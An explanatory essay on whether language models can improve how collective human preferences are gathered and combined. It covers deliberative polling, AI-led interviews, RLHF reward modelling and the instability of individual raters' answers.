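# Whether AI Can Improve the Elicitation and Aggregation of Collective Human Preferences

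## Collective preferences and how an improvement would be judged

A collective preference is what a group of people wants as a whole, such as which immigration policy a country's voters favour or how a product's users would like it to behave. Nobody can observe this directly, so we have to work it out from individuals' preferences. Preference elicitation is finding out what each person wants through questions, interviews or observed choices, and preference aggregation is then combining those preferences into one ranking, choice, statement or set of statements.

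Pollsters have done this with random samples since the 1930s. Public authorities have also brought together randomly selected citizens to discuss an issue and advise on it. The OECD, in *Citizen participation and deliberation*, counted 716 such exercises in 28 of its member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants. More recently, researchers have used language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for almost every step. Whether this improves the result depends on what counts as a better result, which is hard to decide even without AI.

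### From individual answers to a group result

In 2019, researchers asked 523 registered voters whether the government should force undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before they apply to live and work in the US legally. Each voter rated the proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). That rating is the elicited preference, and it leaves out a lot, including the voter's reasons. A 7 from someone worried about wages looks the same as a 7 from someone who thinks queue-jumping is unfair.

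The ratings can be combined by counting supporters or by taking the average. Supporters made up 45% of the sample, according to the organisers' executive summary, *America in One Room*, so the proposal had no majority. Siu's *Deliberative Polling on Immigration* gives the average as 0.536 on a scale from 0 to 1, a little above the midpoint, so the group leaned in favour. The two results differ because some people chose the midpoint, and because an average, unlike a count, gives a 10 more weight than a 6.

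With three or more options, the choice of voting rule can change the winner. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example with seven voters. Four rank the options a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. If the option with the most first places wins, a wins with four. Under the Borda count, which awards two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last, the same rankings make b the winner by 9 points to 8. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, so that none of the three beats both of the others.

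### Surveys and organised deliberation

A survey asks a sample of people a fixed set of questions and counts the answers. Its main merit is that, when well designed, it gives everyone in the population an equal voice, according to Pew Research Center's *Tips for journalists covering polls during election season and beyond* (2024). It is also quick for respondents, and its sampling error is easy to calculate. For a simple random sample of n people and a result near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 98/√n percentage points, or roughly 3 points for 1,000 respondents. This margin covers only sampling error. A guide to polls on Brewminate says the real margin is often about double the reported one, because of other sources of error such as people refusing to answer. Online polls that anyone can join are less reliable because the volunteers may not resemble the population, a risk that PBS's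 *Your guide to understanding polls* points out.

The wording of the question matters at least as much. In a Marquette Law School poll reported by Mahoning Matters, 58% of respondents supported deporting immigrants who were in the US illegally, but 40% did when the question added that these people had lived there for years, had jobs and had no criminal record. When Gallup compared polls on deportation, the highest support, 66%, came from a question without the words "all", "mass" or "millions". Respondents also cannot ask what the pollster means or propose an option that is not listed. Some answer even though they have no opinion (a non-attitude).

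Organised deliberation tries to fix this by giving people information, time and a chance to talk with one another before asking for their views. Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before deciding, and a considered preference is what a person wants after learning about the issue and weighing other views. The two main designs are the deliberative poll and the citizens' assembly. In a deliberative poll, several hundred randomly sampled people fill in a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, talk in moderated small groups, question experts, and then fill in the same questionnaire again in private. They never vote as a group or try to agree. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller (British Columbia's had about 160 members), meets over successive weekends and ends with a joint recommendation.

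All this is expensive. Česnulaitytė, in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, puts the average cost up to 2019 at about €1.82 million for a citizens' assembly and about €67,000 for a citizens' jury, which is smaller, with some 34 members. She had no cost data for deliberative polls. Participants also give up a lot of time. Chwalisz, also writing for the OECD, found an average of 3.7 full meeting days spread over 6.6 weeks. Most people decline such a commitment, and Revel and Pénigaud put the share of invited people who accept a place in a citizens' assembly at about 8 to 13%. Organisers can balance the group by age, sex or education, but they cannot easily correct for whatever makes some people more willing to give up several weekends. Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, concludes that small size and non-response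 make such groups unlikely to be fully representative. A fixed agenda is a problem here too, since the sponsors usually choose the question and the experts.

### America in One Room

The 523 voters rated the immigration proposal as part of a deliberative poll called America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. The participants came from a nationally representative panel and met in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. In groups of about 13, they discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, using briefing papers that experts from opposing sides had checked. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questionnaire twice without attending the event.

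Republican support for the forced-return proposal fell from 79% to 40%, Democratic opposition rose from 63% to 78%, and support in the whole sample fell from 45% to 25%. The control group's views on the issues hardly changed. Democrats also moved away from some positions associated with their own party over the weekend. Their support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%, and their support for a government-funded savings bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%.

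Participants also learned facts relevant to their answers. Siu reports that the share who knew roughly how many undocumented immigrants live in the US rose from about 21% to 74%. The organisers doubt that learning such facts explains the changes in opinion. In earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. America in One Room can't be used to separate these effects, because every participant got the briefings, discussion, experts and a weekend away with strangers. A survey by the Program for Public Consultation in October 2024 suggests that reading may change opinions more than the organisers think. After a briefing and arguments for and against, with no group discussion, only 26% of respondents chose mass deportation and 58% chose a path to citizenship, according to Voice of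 the People's *Support for Mass Deportation Drops Well Below Half*. But the survey also offered respondents an alternative to deportation, which could lower support for deportation even if they learned nothing.

### The trilemma

James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who developed the deliberative poll, argues that democratic institutions face a trilemma. They should treat everyone's views equally, involve as many people as possible, and have those people think the issue through, but familiar institutions that achieve two of these aims tend to lose the third. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use the trilemma to classify existing methods in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* A mass vote is equal and inclusive, but most voters have little reason to study an issue when their ballot is one among millions. An online forum can be open to everyone and full of debate,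 but organised interests and people with spare time dominate it. A deliberative poll is thoughtful, and it is equal because everyone has the same chance of selection, but it leaves out nearly the whole population.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that giving a deliberating group power would require everyone who did not take part to defer blindly to conclusions they may not share. A Republican who favoured forced return in 2019 and was not in Dallas has no way of knowing whether the weekend would have changed his mind. Fishkin answers that governments have to listen to some version of public opinion, and that the informed version is the better guide. That reply is fair if the result is advice but much weaker if it is binding. Fishkin himself would prefer to have nearly everyone deliberate, which brings back the problem of cost.

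AI is of interest because all three goals would be easier to achieve together if software could moderate thousands of small groups, or read a hundred thousand written answers and report their contents accurately.

### Language models and their own need for public input

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict how a passage of text continues. After training on enough writing, it can converse, summarise and estimate how a described person would answer a question. Because it takes free text as input, people no longer have to fit their views into fixed categories before anyone can combine them. One example is Tessler and colleagues' Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that members of a group might jointly endorse.

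Developers of language models also elicit and aggregate preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person would approve of a text, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In a common version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If 60% of raters prefer A, the fitted score for A is about 0.4 higher than the score for B, and training then pushes the language model towards A for all users, including those who prefer B.

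It hardly matters if a few hired raters and a scoring formula determine how a model spells. But when they determine how it responds on abortion, or how bluntly it discusses a medical risk, they settle a question on which the public is divided. A developer cannot avoid settling such questions, since the model has to respond somehow. Developers therefore have their own reason to find out what people want, and some researchers have proposed simulating citizens' assemblies and using the outcomes to align powerful AI systems with human values.

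### What would count as an improvement

The most obvious way to judge an improvement is by accuracy, meaning how close a measured or predicted preference comes to what the person or the population wants. Accuracy depends on the benchmark, which might be the answer people give today, the one they would give after deliberation, or what they later do. For example, support for the forced-return proposal fell from 45% on one questionnaire to 25% on the next, though the same people answered an identically worded question. A language model that predicted the first set of answers perfectly would overestimate support on the second by 20 points.

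Revel and Pénigaud argue that the problem goes deeper than choosing between benchmarks, because the setting in which people are asked for a preference helps to form it. People respond to the alternatives they believe are available. They may vote one way in secret, where nobody can put pressure on them, and another way in public, where they have to answer for their choice, and neither vote is obviously the real one. Defensible counting rules also pick different winners. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that there is no standard of the collective will independent of the procedure that produced it. There are only "reasonable representations" of public opinion, which respond to real changes in what people want but are interpretations and can be wrong. They would therefore use AI tools to help a public understand itself, and never to make binding decisions.

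Some of the usual evidence for this view is weaker than it looks. The two Marquette questions describe different groups of people, and a respondent can consistently support deporting illegal immigrants in general but oppose deporting those who are settled and have jobs. Public Pulse's *Deportation Policies*, a Stanford review of polling, finds a similar pattern, with broad support for the general idea and reluctance to deport people with roots and families. America in One Room is better evidence for Revel and Pénigaud's view, because answers changed even though the wording stayed the same. Their argument still allows a measurement to be wrong about a given setting. For example, a poll is inaccurate if it reports 60% support when 45% of the population would have said yes in that setting. A claim that AI makes elicitation more accurate therefore has to specify the setting.

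Representativeness depends on whether the participants resemble the population, in their opinions as well as their age and sex, and on whether the output reflects what they said. Even a perfect sample is of little use if the summary leaves out what a third of the participants said.

Response stability is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. A person may reasonably change their answer after a weekend of argument, but a change for no apparent reason suggests that the first answer meant little. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the Dallas participants again ten months later. Views on the 26 most polarised proposals had largely returned to where they were before the weekend, and the effect relative to the control group seemed to disappear. They argue that a consultation is meant to capture what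 people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable for a government that wants advice that month, but less reassuring for anyone who hopes to write the considered preference into a long-lived rule. The weekend did have a lasting effect on voting intentions. A year on, the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump was 28.2 points among participants and 3.8 points in the control group.

A collective result can be stable even when individual answers are not. If ten people switch from yes to no and ten others switch from no to yes, the percentage stays the same. In a close contest, though, two voters changing their minds can change the winner. The direct way to test stability is to repeat the exercise. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened the same online juries on similar cases but changed the members' pseudonyms,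 so that nobody knew they had deliberated together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals. This was partly because discussion strengthened whatever majority existed at the start, so a group can be consistent without having weighed the arguments especially well.

Acceptance by participants is the easiest criterion to measure and also the easiest to over-interpret. It covers both whether people liked the process and whether they endorse its outcome. In Dallas, 98% of participants rated the process valuable, and over 90% strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. These figures concern only the process, because participants had no joint text to endorse. A slanted briefing could have earned the same ratings if no participant had noticed the slant.

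## Interviewing people with a language model

A questionnaire can record that a voter rates forced return at 7 out of 10, but not why, unless its designer thought to ask. Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, but human interviewers are expensive, so researchers have mostly had to choose between a few dozen interviews and a few thousand questionnaires. AI interviewers would remove the need to choose, provided the interviews are good enough.

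### How an AI interview works

*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interviews people by text chat. The researcher first writes a topic guide with the main questions, sample follow-ups and background notes for the model. The system can ask the main questions word for word, so that everyone answers the same ones, or reword them to fit what the person has already said.

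After each answer, a language model reads the conversation so far and writes a follow-up question. If someone writes that deportation "depends on the person", the follow-up might be about which people should stay. A language model also checks whether the person has refused to answer and whether there have been enough follow-ups. If either is true, the interview moves on to the next main question. A third check identifies main questions that the person has already answered.

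After an interview, the researcher codes the transcript by assigning each passage to a category, such as "worried about wages", to count the answers. People need the transcript whether they do the coding themselves or check a model's coding. Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, collected AI-written summaries from 66 participants instead of full transcripts, so they could not check the summaries against what people had said. Two of the summaries covered a different topic from the one on record.

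Unlike a fixed questionnaire, an AI interviewer can clear up vague answers and pursue unexpected ones. But the results are harder to compare, since two people who got different follow-ups have not answered the same questions. It isn't settled whether the benefit of follow-ups outweighs this drawback. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain et al., 2025) cites two studies suggesting that a model's follow-ups can deepen answers, and one in which feedback was less in-depth with GPT-4 than with a list of follow-ups written in advance. An AI interviewer that works from text misses tone of voice and may be worse than a human at building trust. But people may be franker with a machine about sensitive subjects such as money or sex.

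### The Copenhagen experiment

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) ran what they call the first direct comparison of the data from AI-led and human-led interviews. They randomly assigned university students to an AI or a human interviewer and analysed 41 interviews about how students seek help with their studies, 20 by AI and 21 by humans. Both groups used the same chat window and interview guide, and the students knew which kind of interviewer they had. The AI interviewer ran on OpenHermes 2.5, a small model (7 billion parameters). The two human interviewers had some training but were not experts. Two coders, who were not told which group the answers came from, rated a sample of them for relevance and specificity (how concrete and detailed they were).

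| Average per interview, unless stated | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters in total | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Median duration, minutes | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| Seconds to produce the next question | 3 | 39 |
| Specificity, 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance, 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

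The AI-led interviews produced answers to more than twice as many questions as the human-led ones, and about 65% more text. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, even with only 41 people. But the number of questions partly depends on a limit the researchers set, since seven of the AI-led interviews ran until they reached the maximum of 44. Individual answers were longer in the human-led interviews, but that difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

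The trial is much less informative about quality. For specificity, the data are compatible with anything from a human advantage of 0.71 points to an AI advantage of 0.36 on a five-point scale, so the trial was too small to rule out a human advantage of half a point. The relevance result is more precise and rules out a difference of more than about a tenth of a point. But nearly every answer got the top relevance score, so the scores show only that students stayed on the subject.

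The figures also cover the AI interviewer only after it was repaired. On the first day, it repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview. Guven and colleagues excluded all four AI interviews from that day but kept the four human ones. This is reasonable for measuring how well a working system performs, but it leaves out a failure that affected 4 of the 24 students assigned to the AI.

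A current model would probably ask better follow-up questions than the 7-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by 2026 standards. A human expert talking face to face would probably do better too, because typing takes away much of what a good interviewer does.

### Voice interviews and very large projects

Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, tested an AI voice interviewer on a 123-question omnibus survey run by the US polling firm SSRS. They sampled 104 members of the firm's panel, all of whom had chosen to take surveys by phone and had not opted out of automated ones. Seventy picked up. Of these, 29 hung up during the introduction, which told them they were talking to an AI, 11 stopped partway and 30 finished. The system randomly gave some people a 46-question version instead. Of those who started the full version, 57% finished.

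No human interviewers made the same calls, so we can't tell how many of the 29 would have hung up on a person. Among those who finished, 86% rated the experience neutral or better, but that figure leaves out everyone who disliked it enough to hang up. All the authors work for either SSRS or VKL Research, which built the system.

In an earlier round of calls, the system made a worse mistake. When someone answered "liberal" and the options were "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", it sometimes chose "somewhat liberal" without asking. The developers then made it ask which one the person meant. The system can also mishear people. Tirumala and colleagues cite an average word error rate of about 11% for live transcription. These errors matter most for open questions, where there is no list of valid answers to check against. Researchers can correct some of them afterwards if they keep the recording.

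The largest randomised trial of AI voice interviews comes from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel assigned 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by human recruiters or AI voice agents, and human recruiters made the decisions in both cases. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), adds that 18% more started a job and 17% more were still there after 30 days. Since the last two figures are nearly equal, the extra hires seem to have stayed about as often as the others, which suggests that the AI interviews didn't just make weak applicants look good. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports technical glitches in about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review them. Job applicants have a strong reason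 to keep talking, which most survey respondents lack.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run the biggest opinion project. It first tried its AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals. In December 2025, it interviewed Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that Anthropic interviewed 80,508 people in seven days and that Claude also classified their answers. These people already used Claude and agreed to talk to it about AI, so the number of interviews doesn't show how well they represent anyone else. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 0.3 points, doesn't apply to them.

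### Choosing the most informative question

Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), had language models ask people what they wanted, using open questions or invented borderline cases. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote on their own.

Information theory gives a way to compare possible questions. If the model expects a yes with probability p, the uncertainty about the answer, called its entropy, is

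H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the unit is the bit. Suppose someone supports deporting illegal immigrants. The model is 90% sure that this person would deport someone convicted of a violent crime, so asking about that yields only about 0.47 bits. It has no idea whether the person would deport someone with a job who has lived in the country for 15 years. That question splits 50/50 and yields 1 bit, so the model should ask it first. After the answer, it updates its estimates and compares the remaining questions again. It can stop when none of them would yield much.

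*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa et al., 2024) divides the interview between a language model and a statistical model. The language model identifies features that might matter to the person, the statistical model picks the most informative question about those features, and the language model puts that question into ordinary words. In the paper's user studies, the combination did better than earlier methods based on either kind of model.

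The simple formula assumes that people answer reliably. If someone has no opinion and picks at random, the answer has 1 bit of entropy but reveals nothing about what they want. If people give the wrong answer one time in ten, the 50/50 question yields only 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about their preference. An interviewer that chooses questions only by their entropy could therefore favour those on which people have no settled view, unless repeat-question tests have identified them.

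There is also some disagreement about whether the conversation helps. *Deliberative Machines*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found that a dialogue that prompted people to reflect gave more accurate models of their preferences than methods without reflection. (Reflection may also change the preferences, which is the purpose of some AI-guided reflection trials.) But in a simulated marketplace described in Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, most of the gain came from having a model read the customers' free text, and follow-up questions added little. The simulated customers had preferences fixed in advance, so this result is weak evidence about people who are still making up their minds.

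### Do inferred preferences lead to better outcomes?

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested whether a language model could use people's written descriptions of their preferences to get them things they prefer. They asked 781 online workers to describe the tasks they liked and disliked and then rank 50 tasks. Most people ordered their favourites and left much of the list in its random starting order. Fully sorting a randomly ordered list of 50 takes about 39 moves, but the average final ranking was only about 19 moves from its starting order.

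A language model then turned each description into a score for every task. The score was the model's estimate of the probability p at which the person would be indifferent between getting the task for certain and a gamble that gave them their favourite task with probability p and their least favourite otherwise. The favourite came from the person's own ranking, so the scores did not depend only on the free text.

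Rusak and colleagues used these data to simulate three ways of assigning one task to each worker:

- **Random serial dictatorship:** workers choose in random order, and each gets the highest remaining task on their own ranking.
- **Single application:** each worker applies for one task, and a lottery decides if several want the same one.
- **Hylland–Zeckhauser:** workers get equal budgets of artificial money to spend on chances of getting tasks. This method used the model's scores.

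Two days later, 704 of the workers came back and chose between the tasks that the three methods had assigned them, without knowing which method had assigned which task. When the workers in a simulated market wanted different tasks, about 45% chose the one from the single-application method and about 35% chose the one from random serial dictatorship. When they competed for the same tasks, the model-based assignment became much more popular, but the one from random serial dictatorship was the most popular.

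According to the abstract, participants preferred the LLM-generated matches to simpler alternatives under heavy competition. This overstates the result, because the most popular method in that condition used people's own incomplete rankings. The experiment also changed the source of the preferences and the assignment method together, so it can't show how much the model's scores contributed. Running Hylland–Zeckhauser on scores derived from people's own rankings would have helped separate the two. Still, the final choice is a better test than asking whether people liked the interview, because it compares the inferred preferences with something people then chose. According to Strange Loop Canon, a newer experiment by the same researchers used between 10 and 100 options and found that written descriptions held up better than rankings as the list grew. One would expect a model to help most with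 long lists, because people tire of ranking.

### How AI interviews fail

Shallow follow-ups are the most common complaint. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers on 450 people and found that repetitive questioning was the most frequent failure in the worst-rated interviews. One participant objected, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question". All five interviewers ran on the same language model, so the differences between them came from their design. The interviewer that covered the guide best asked specific questions about each subtopic and moved on once the person had covered it. Skipped questions and repeated answers are warning signs, but a lack of complaints doesn't prove that an interview is going well, because participants who felt uncomfortable often didn't tell the interviewer and reported it in the survey afterwards.

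Leading questions are harder to spot, because the answers can look good. "What worries you about deportation?" assumes that the respondent is worried. Ivey and colleagues count such questions by having a model read the transcripts, and its judgements agreed with human experts' about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Researchers can also give random halves of the sample opposite wordings and compare the answers. The risk is greater than with a badly worded questionnaire, because a language model can repeat its slant in every follow-up and can be persuasive.

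Drop-out distorts the result when the people who leave differ from those who stay. If half of a sample supports a proposal, and 70% of supporters but only 50% of opponents finish the interview, support among those who finish is 58%. Gheyi and colleagues found that 91% of their participants rated the experience positively, but they had no record of who had started and given up. A short questionnaire before the interview would let researchers compare those who finish with those who leave.

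Longer answers don't necessarily reflect what a person thinks more accurately. Ivey and colleagues partly correct for this by multiplying the length of each answer by a relevance score from 0 to 2, so a long but irrelevant answer scores zero. But a long relevant answer still scores higher than a short one, even if the short one is exactly what the person thinks. A better check is to predict from the transcript how the person would choose between options that never came up in the interview, and then ask them to choose.

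## Testing whether answers reflect stable preferences

Checking an interview against a later choice assumes that the person would choose the same way twice, but people often don't. Someone may rate the forced-return proposal 7 on Monday and 4 on Thursday without having heard anything new, so it is unclear which answer a model should have predicted.

### Why an answer may not express a settled view

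Many people answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) compared the answers the same Americans gave to the same political questions over several years. In some cases, only 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Philip Converse* (2007), compared with the 10 in 20 expected from tossing a coin. If everyone either had a fixed view or tossed a coin, 13 in 20 would mean that only 30% had a fixed view, because half of the other 70% would repeat their answer by chance.

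Converse attributed most of the switching to guessing. If he was right, people who switched sides between the first and second interviews should give a third answer unrelated to their second, whereas people who had really changed their minds should keep their new view. Vague questions can also produce inconsistent answers from people who do have opinions, so a low repeat rate doesn't prove that respondents lack them.

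Other people have relevant values but no ready-made answer. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* argues that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the way the question is asked influences the result. For example, people may choose A over B when they compare the two directly, but rate B higher when they score each one on a numerical scale. If they were reporting a settled preference, both methods would give the same order.

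People with firm views can also understand a question differently from one another. If a survey asks whether a chatbot's reply was "helpful", one person may take this to mean informative and another comforting. Each may rate the reply the same way every time they are asked, so both pass a repeat test. But averaging their ratings combines answers to two different questions.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, match these problems to tests:

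| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The person has no opinion | Ask the same question again in a later session |
| The wording determines the answer | Ask an equivalent question in different words |
| The person picks an option because of its position | Change the order of the options |
| People understand the question differently | Ask them what it means, or look for questions on which otherwise similar groups diverge |

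The match is only approximate, because someone who constructs an answer from whatever comes to mind may also fail a repeat test if different things come to mind the second time.

### The kidney experiment

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of child dependants, life years gained from a transplant and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. They analysed the 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions.

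Response stability for one person and one comparison is

RS = (times the person chose their usual patient) / (times the person saw the comparison)

where the usual patient is the one they chose at least half the time. Someone who chose patient A in 8 out of 10 presentations has a stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were evenly split.

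An instability of 20% is high on this measure. The formula treats whichever patient the person chose more often as their real choice, so the score can't fall below 0.5. Someone who tossed a coin at each of six presentations would score about 0.66 on average, or 34% instability. The least stable comparison therefore had more than half the instability that random choice would produce.

Carelessness is probably not the main reason people's answers changed. Their answers were less stable if the comparison was difficult by their own priorities, and if they weighed more features. Answers were also slightly less stable if people took longer, whereas careless people would be expected to answer quickly. Individuals wavered on the same comparisons that divided the participants most. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, found the same link,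 with fewer than 50 participants per study. So some of the apparent disagreement between people may come from inconsistency in each person's own answers.

Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict the choices. They compared stable people with unstable people, whose answers to the repeated comparisons varied and whose separate sessions produced conflicting models. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an old language model trained on everyone's choices together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models for both groups.

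Part of the gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual choice at random 20% of the time, no model can get its error rate for that choice below 20%. But in three of the four tests, errors for the unstable group also became more frequent with time since training. Random switching at a constant rate wouldn't cause that, so either these people's priorities drifted or their answers became more random as they got tired.

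The participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices, and doctors may be more consistent. But only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, and those who did are probably more conscientious than average.

### Random errors and directional errors

Suppose that 55% of a population supports a proposal, and that everyone gives the wrong answer at random 15% of the time. Measured support is then

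0.55 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.535

or 53.5%. In general, if a share q of answers flips at random, the distance from 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2q. Here that factor is 0.7, so a lead of 5 points over the halfway mark becomes 3.5. The majority is still on the right side, but a pollster needs about twice as many respondents to be equally sure of it.

Researchers can correct for this kind of error by asking the question twice. Two answers from the same person differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 25.5% in this example. From that they can work out that q is 15% and true support is (0.535 − 0.15)/0.7 = 55%.

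Errors in one direction do much more harm. Suppose opponents always answer correctly, but the wording makes support sound heartless and 15% of supporters say no. Measured support falls to 0.55 × 0.85, or 46.75%, which is no longer a majority. Fewer people give a wrong answer than in the first example (about 8% of the sample instead of 15%), but their errors don't cancel out. A bigger sample only makes the pollster more confident in the wrong result. Repeating the question may not expose the problem either, because the wording can push the same people the same way again.

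Both kinds of error appear in data that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, in which people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for a chatbot to help with various requests. One pair of requests asked in different words how to look for security flaws in an app. About 22% of raters scored the two more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only 1.1 points. Another pair asked for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. About 24% of raters scored these more than 30 points apart, and the averages differed by 14.9 points. Individual raters were about as inconsistent on both pairs, but their inconsistency changed the result only for the second.

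One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and that judgment is debatable for the reactor pair. The version with the lower average is a question about how to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds more like a legitimate aim than raising reactivity while ignoring alarms. Some raters may therefore have been responding to a real difference between the two versions.

### Inconsistent raters in AI training data

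The harm ratings come from *PluriHarms* (2026), one of two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues used to test whether RLHF data reflect real preferences. The other, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot replies. In both, the researchers compared each person's ratings of similar items and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent. In PRISM, the rate was 20% of 683 pairs in the main count but about 55% in a robustness check that included many more pairs, so the PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

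PRISM also contains identical exchanges that the same person rated more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" ratings of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers studied 44 cases in which ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 25 of them (57%) to non-attitudes. They based this classification on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, the 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among raters generally.

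Their most striking claim is that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points. But this analysis didn't use repeated questions. For each person and theme, such as privacy or self-harm, it used

inconsistency = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (variance expected if the prompts were grouped at random)

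This measure is based on how much a person's ratings vary across prompts on the same theme, which is only loosely related to whether they would change their mind. Someone who thinks some privacy questions are harmless and others dangerous can score high, even if they would repeat every rating exactly.

The two headline figures, 18.6% and 13.2 points, also overstate the effect of removing less consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median for consistency and simulated panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reached a different majority judgement on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% seems to combine both counts. If so, removing the less consistent half would change about 11% of judgements. The 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves'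 average ratings, so removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

### Whether removing unstable people distorts the sample

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, race, education, income and political views barely predicted which raters were inconsistent. Removing the inconsistent raters would therefore probably change the sample's demographic make-up very little, though the analysis included only 97 raters and could not rule out small differences.

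However, removing the less consistent half of the raters would make the sample stricter, because they rated the prompts as less harmful. This would be a correction if their lower ratings were mistakes, but it would exclude a real part of public opinion if those ratings reflect a more permissive view or a habit of judging each request separately. The variance measure can't distinguish these possibilities. *PluriHarms* gives some reason to suspect the ratings weren't mistakes, since models tailored to individual raters predicted their ratings better than models of the consensus did. That would be unlikely if disagreement were mostly noise.

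The same thing can happen with a proper repeat test. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a proposal, and 20% of the supporters and 40% of the opponents fail the test. Removing everyone who failed leaves 48 supporters and 24 opponents, so support rises from 60% to 67%. A pollster who publishes only the second figure is presenting the views of people with settled opinions as those of the whole population.

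It is usually better to keep these people in the sample, report how many have no settled view, and give the result with and without their answers. Instability on one question is also a poor reason to discard someone's answers to all the others. For training AI, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, but they say it is not yet known whether this produces better reward models.

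### When a preference counts as stable

A person's preference is stable in the fullest sense if they give about the same answer:

- when someone asks again, after a long enough gap that they aren't just remembering their first answer;
- when someone uses equivalent wording or puts the options in a different order;
- after they have learned the relevant facts and heard good arguments against their view.

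Researchers need to define "about the same" in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest allowing a difference of up to 15 points on a 100-point scale and one point on a five-point scale.

Someone who changes their mind for good reasons can still meet these conditions later, if they give the new answer when asked again, when the question is reworded and after hearing further arguments. But meeting all three conditions doesn't show that a view is wise, since a stubborn person who ignores every argument meets them easily. The conditions apply only to individuals, and even when each person's preferences are stable, the group's choice can change with the voting rule.

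Many of the more stable participants in the kidney experiment relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have grown tired of reading eight features per patient. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which from choices alone, because they don't include people's reasons. An AI system should follow the later choices if the change came from reflection, but the earlier ones if it came from fatigue.

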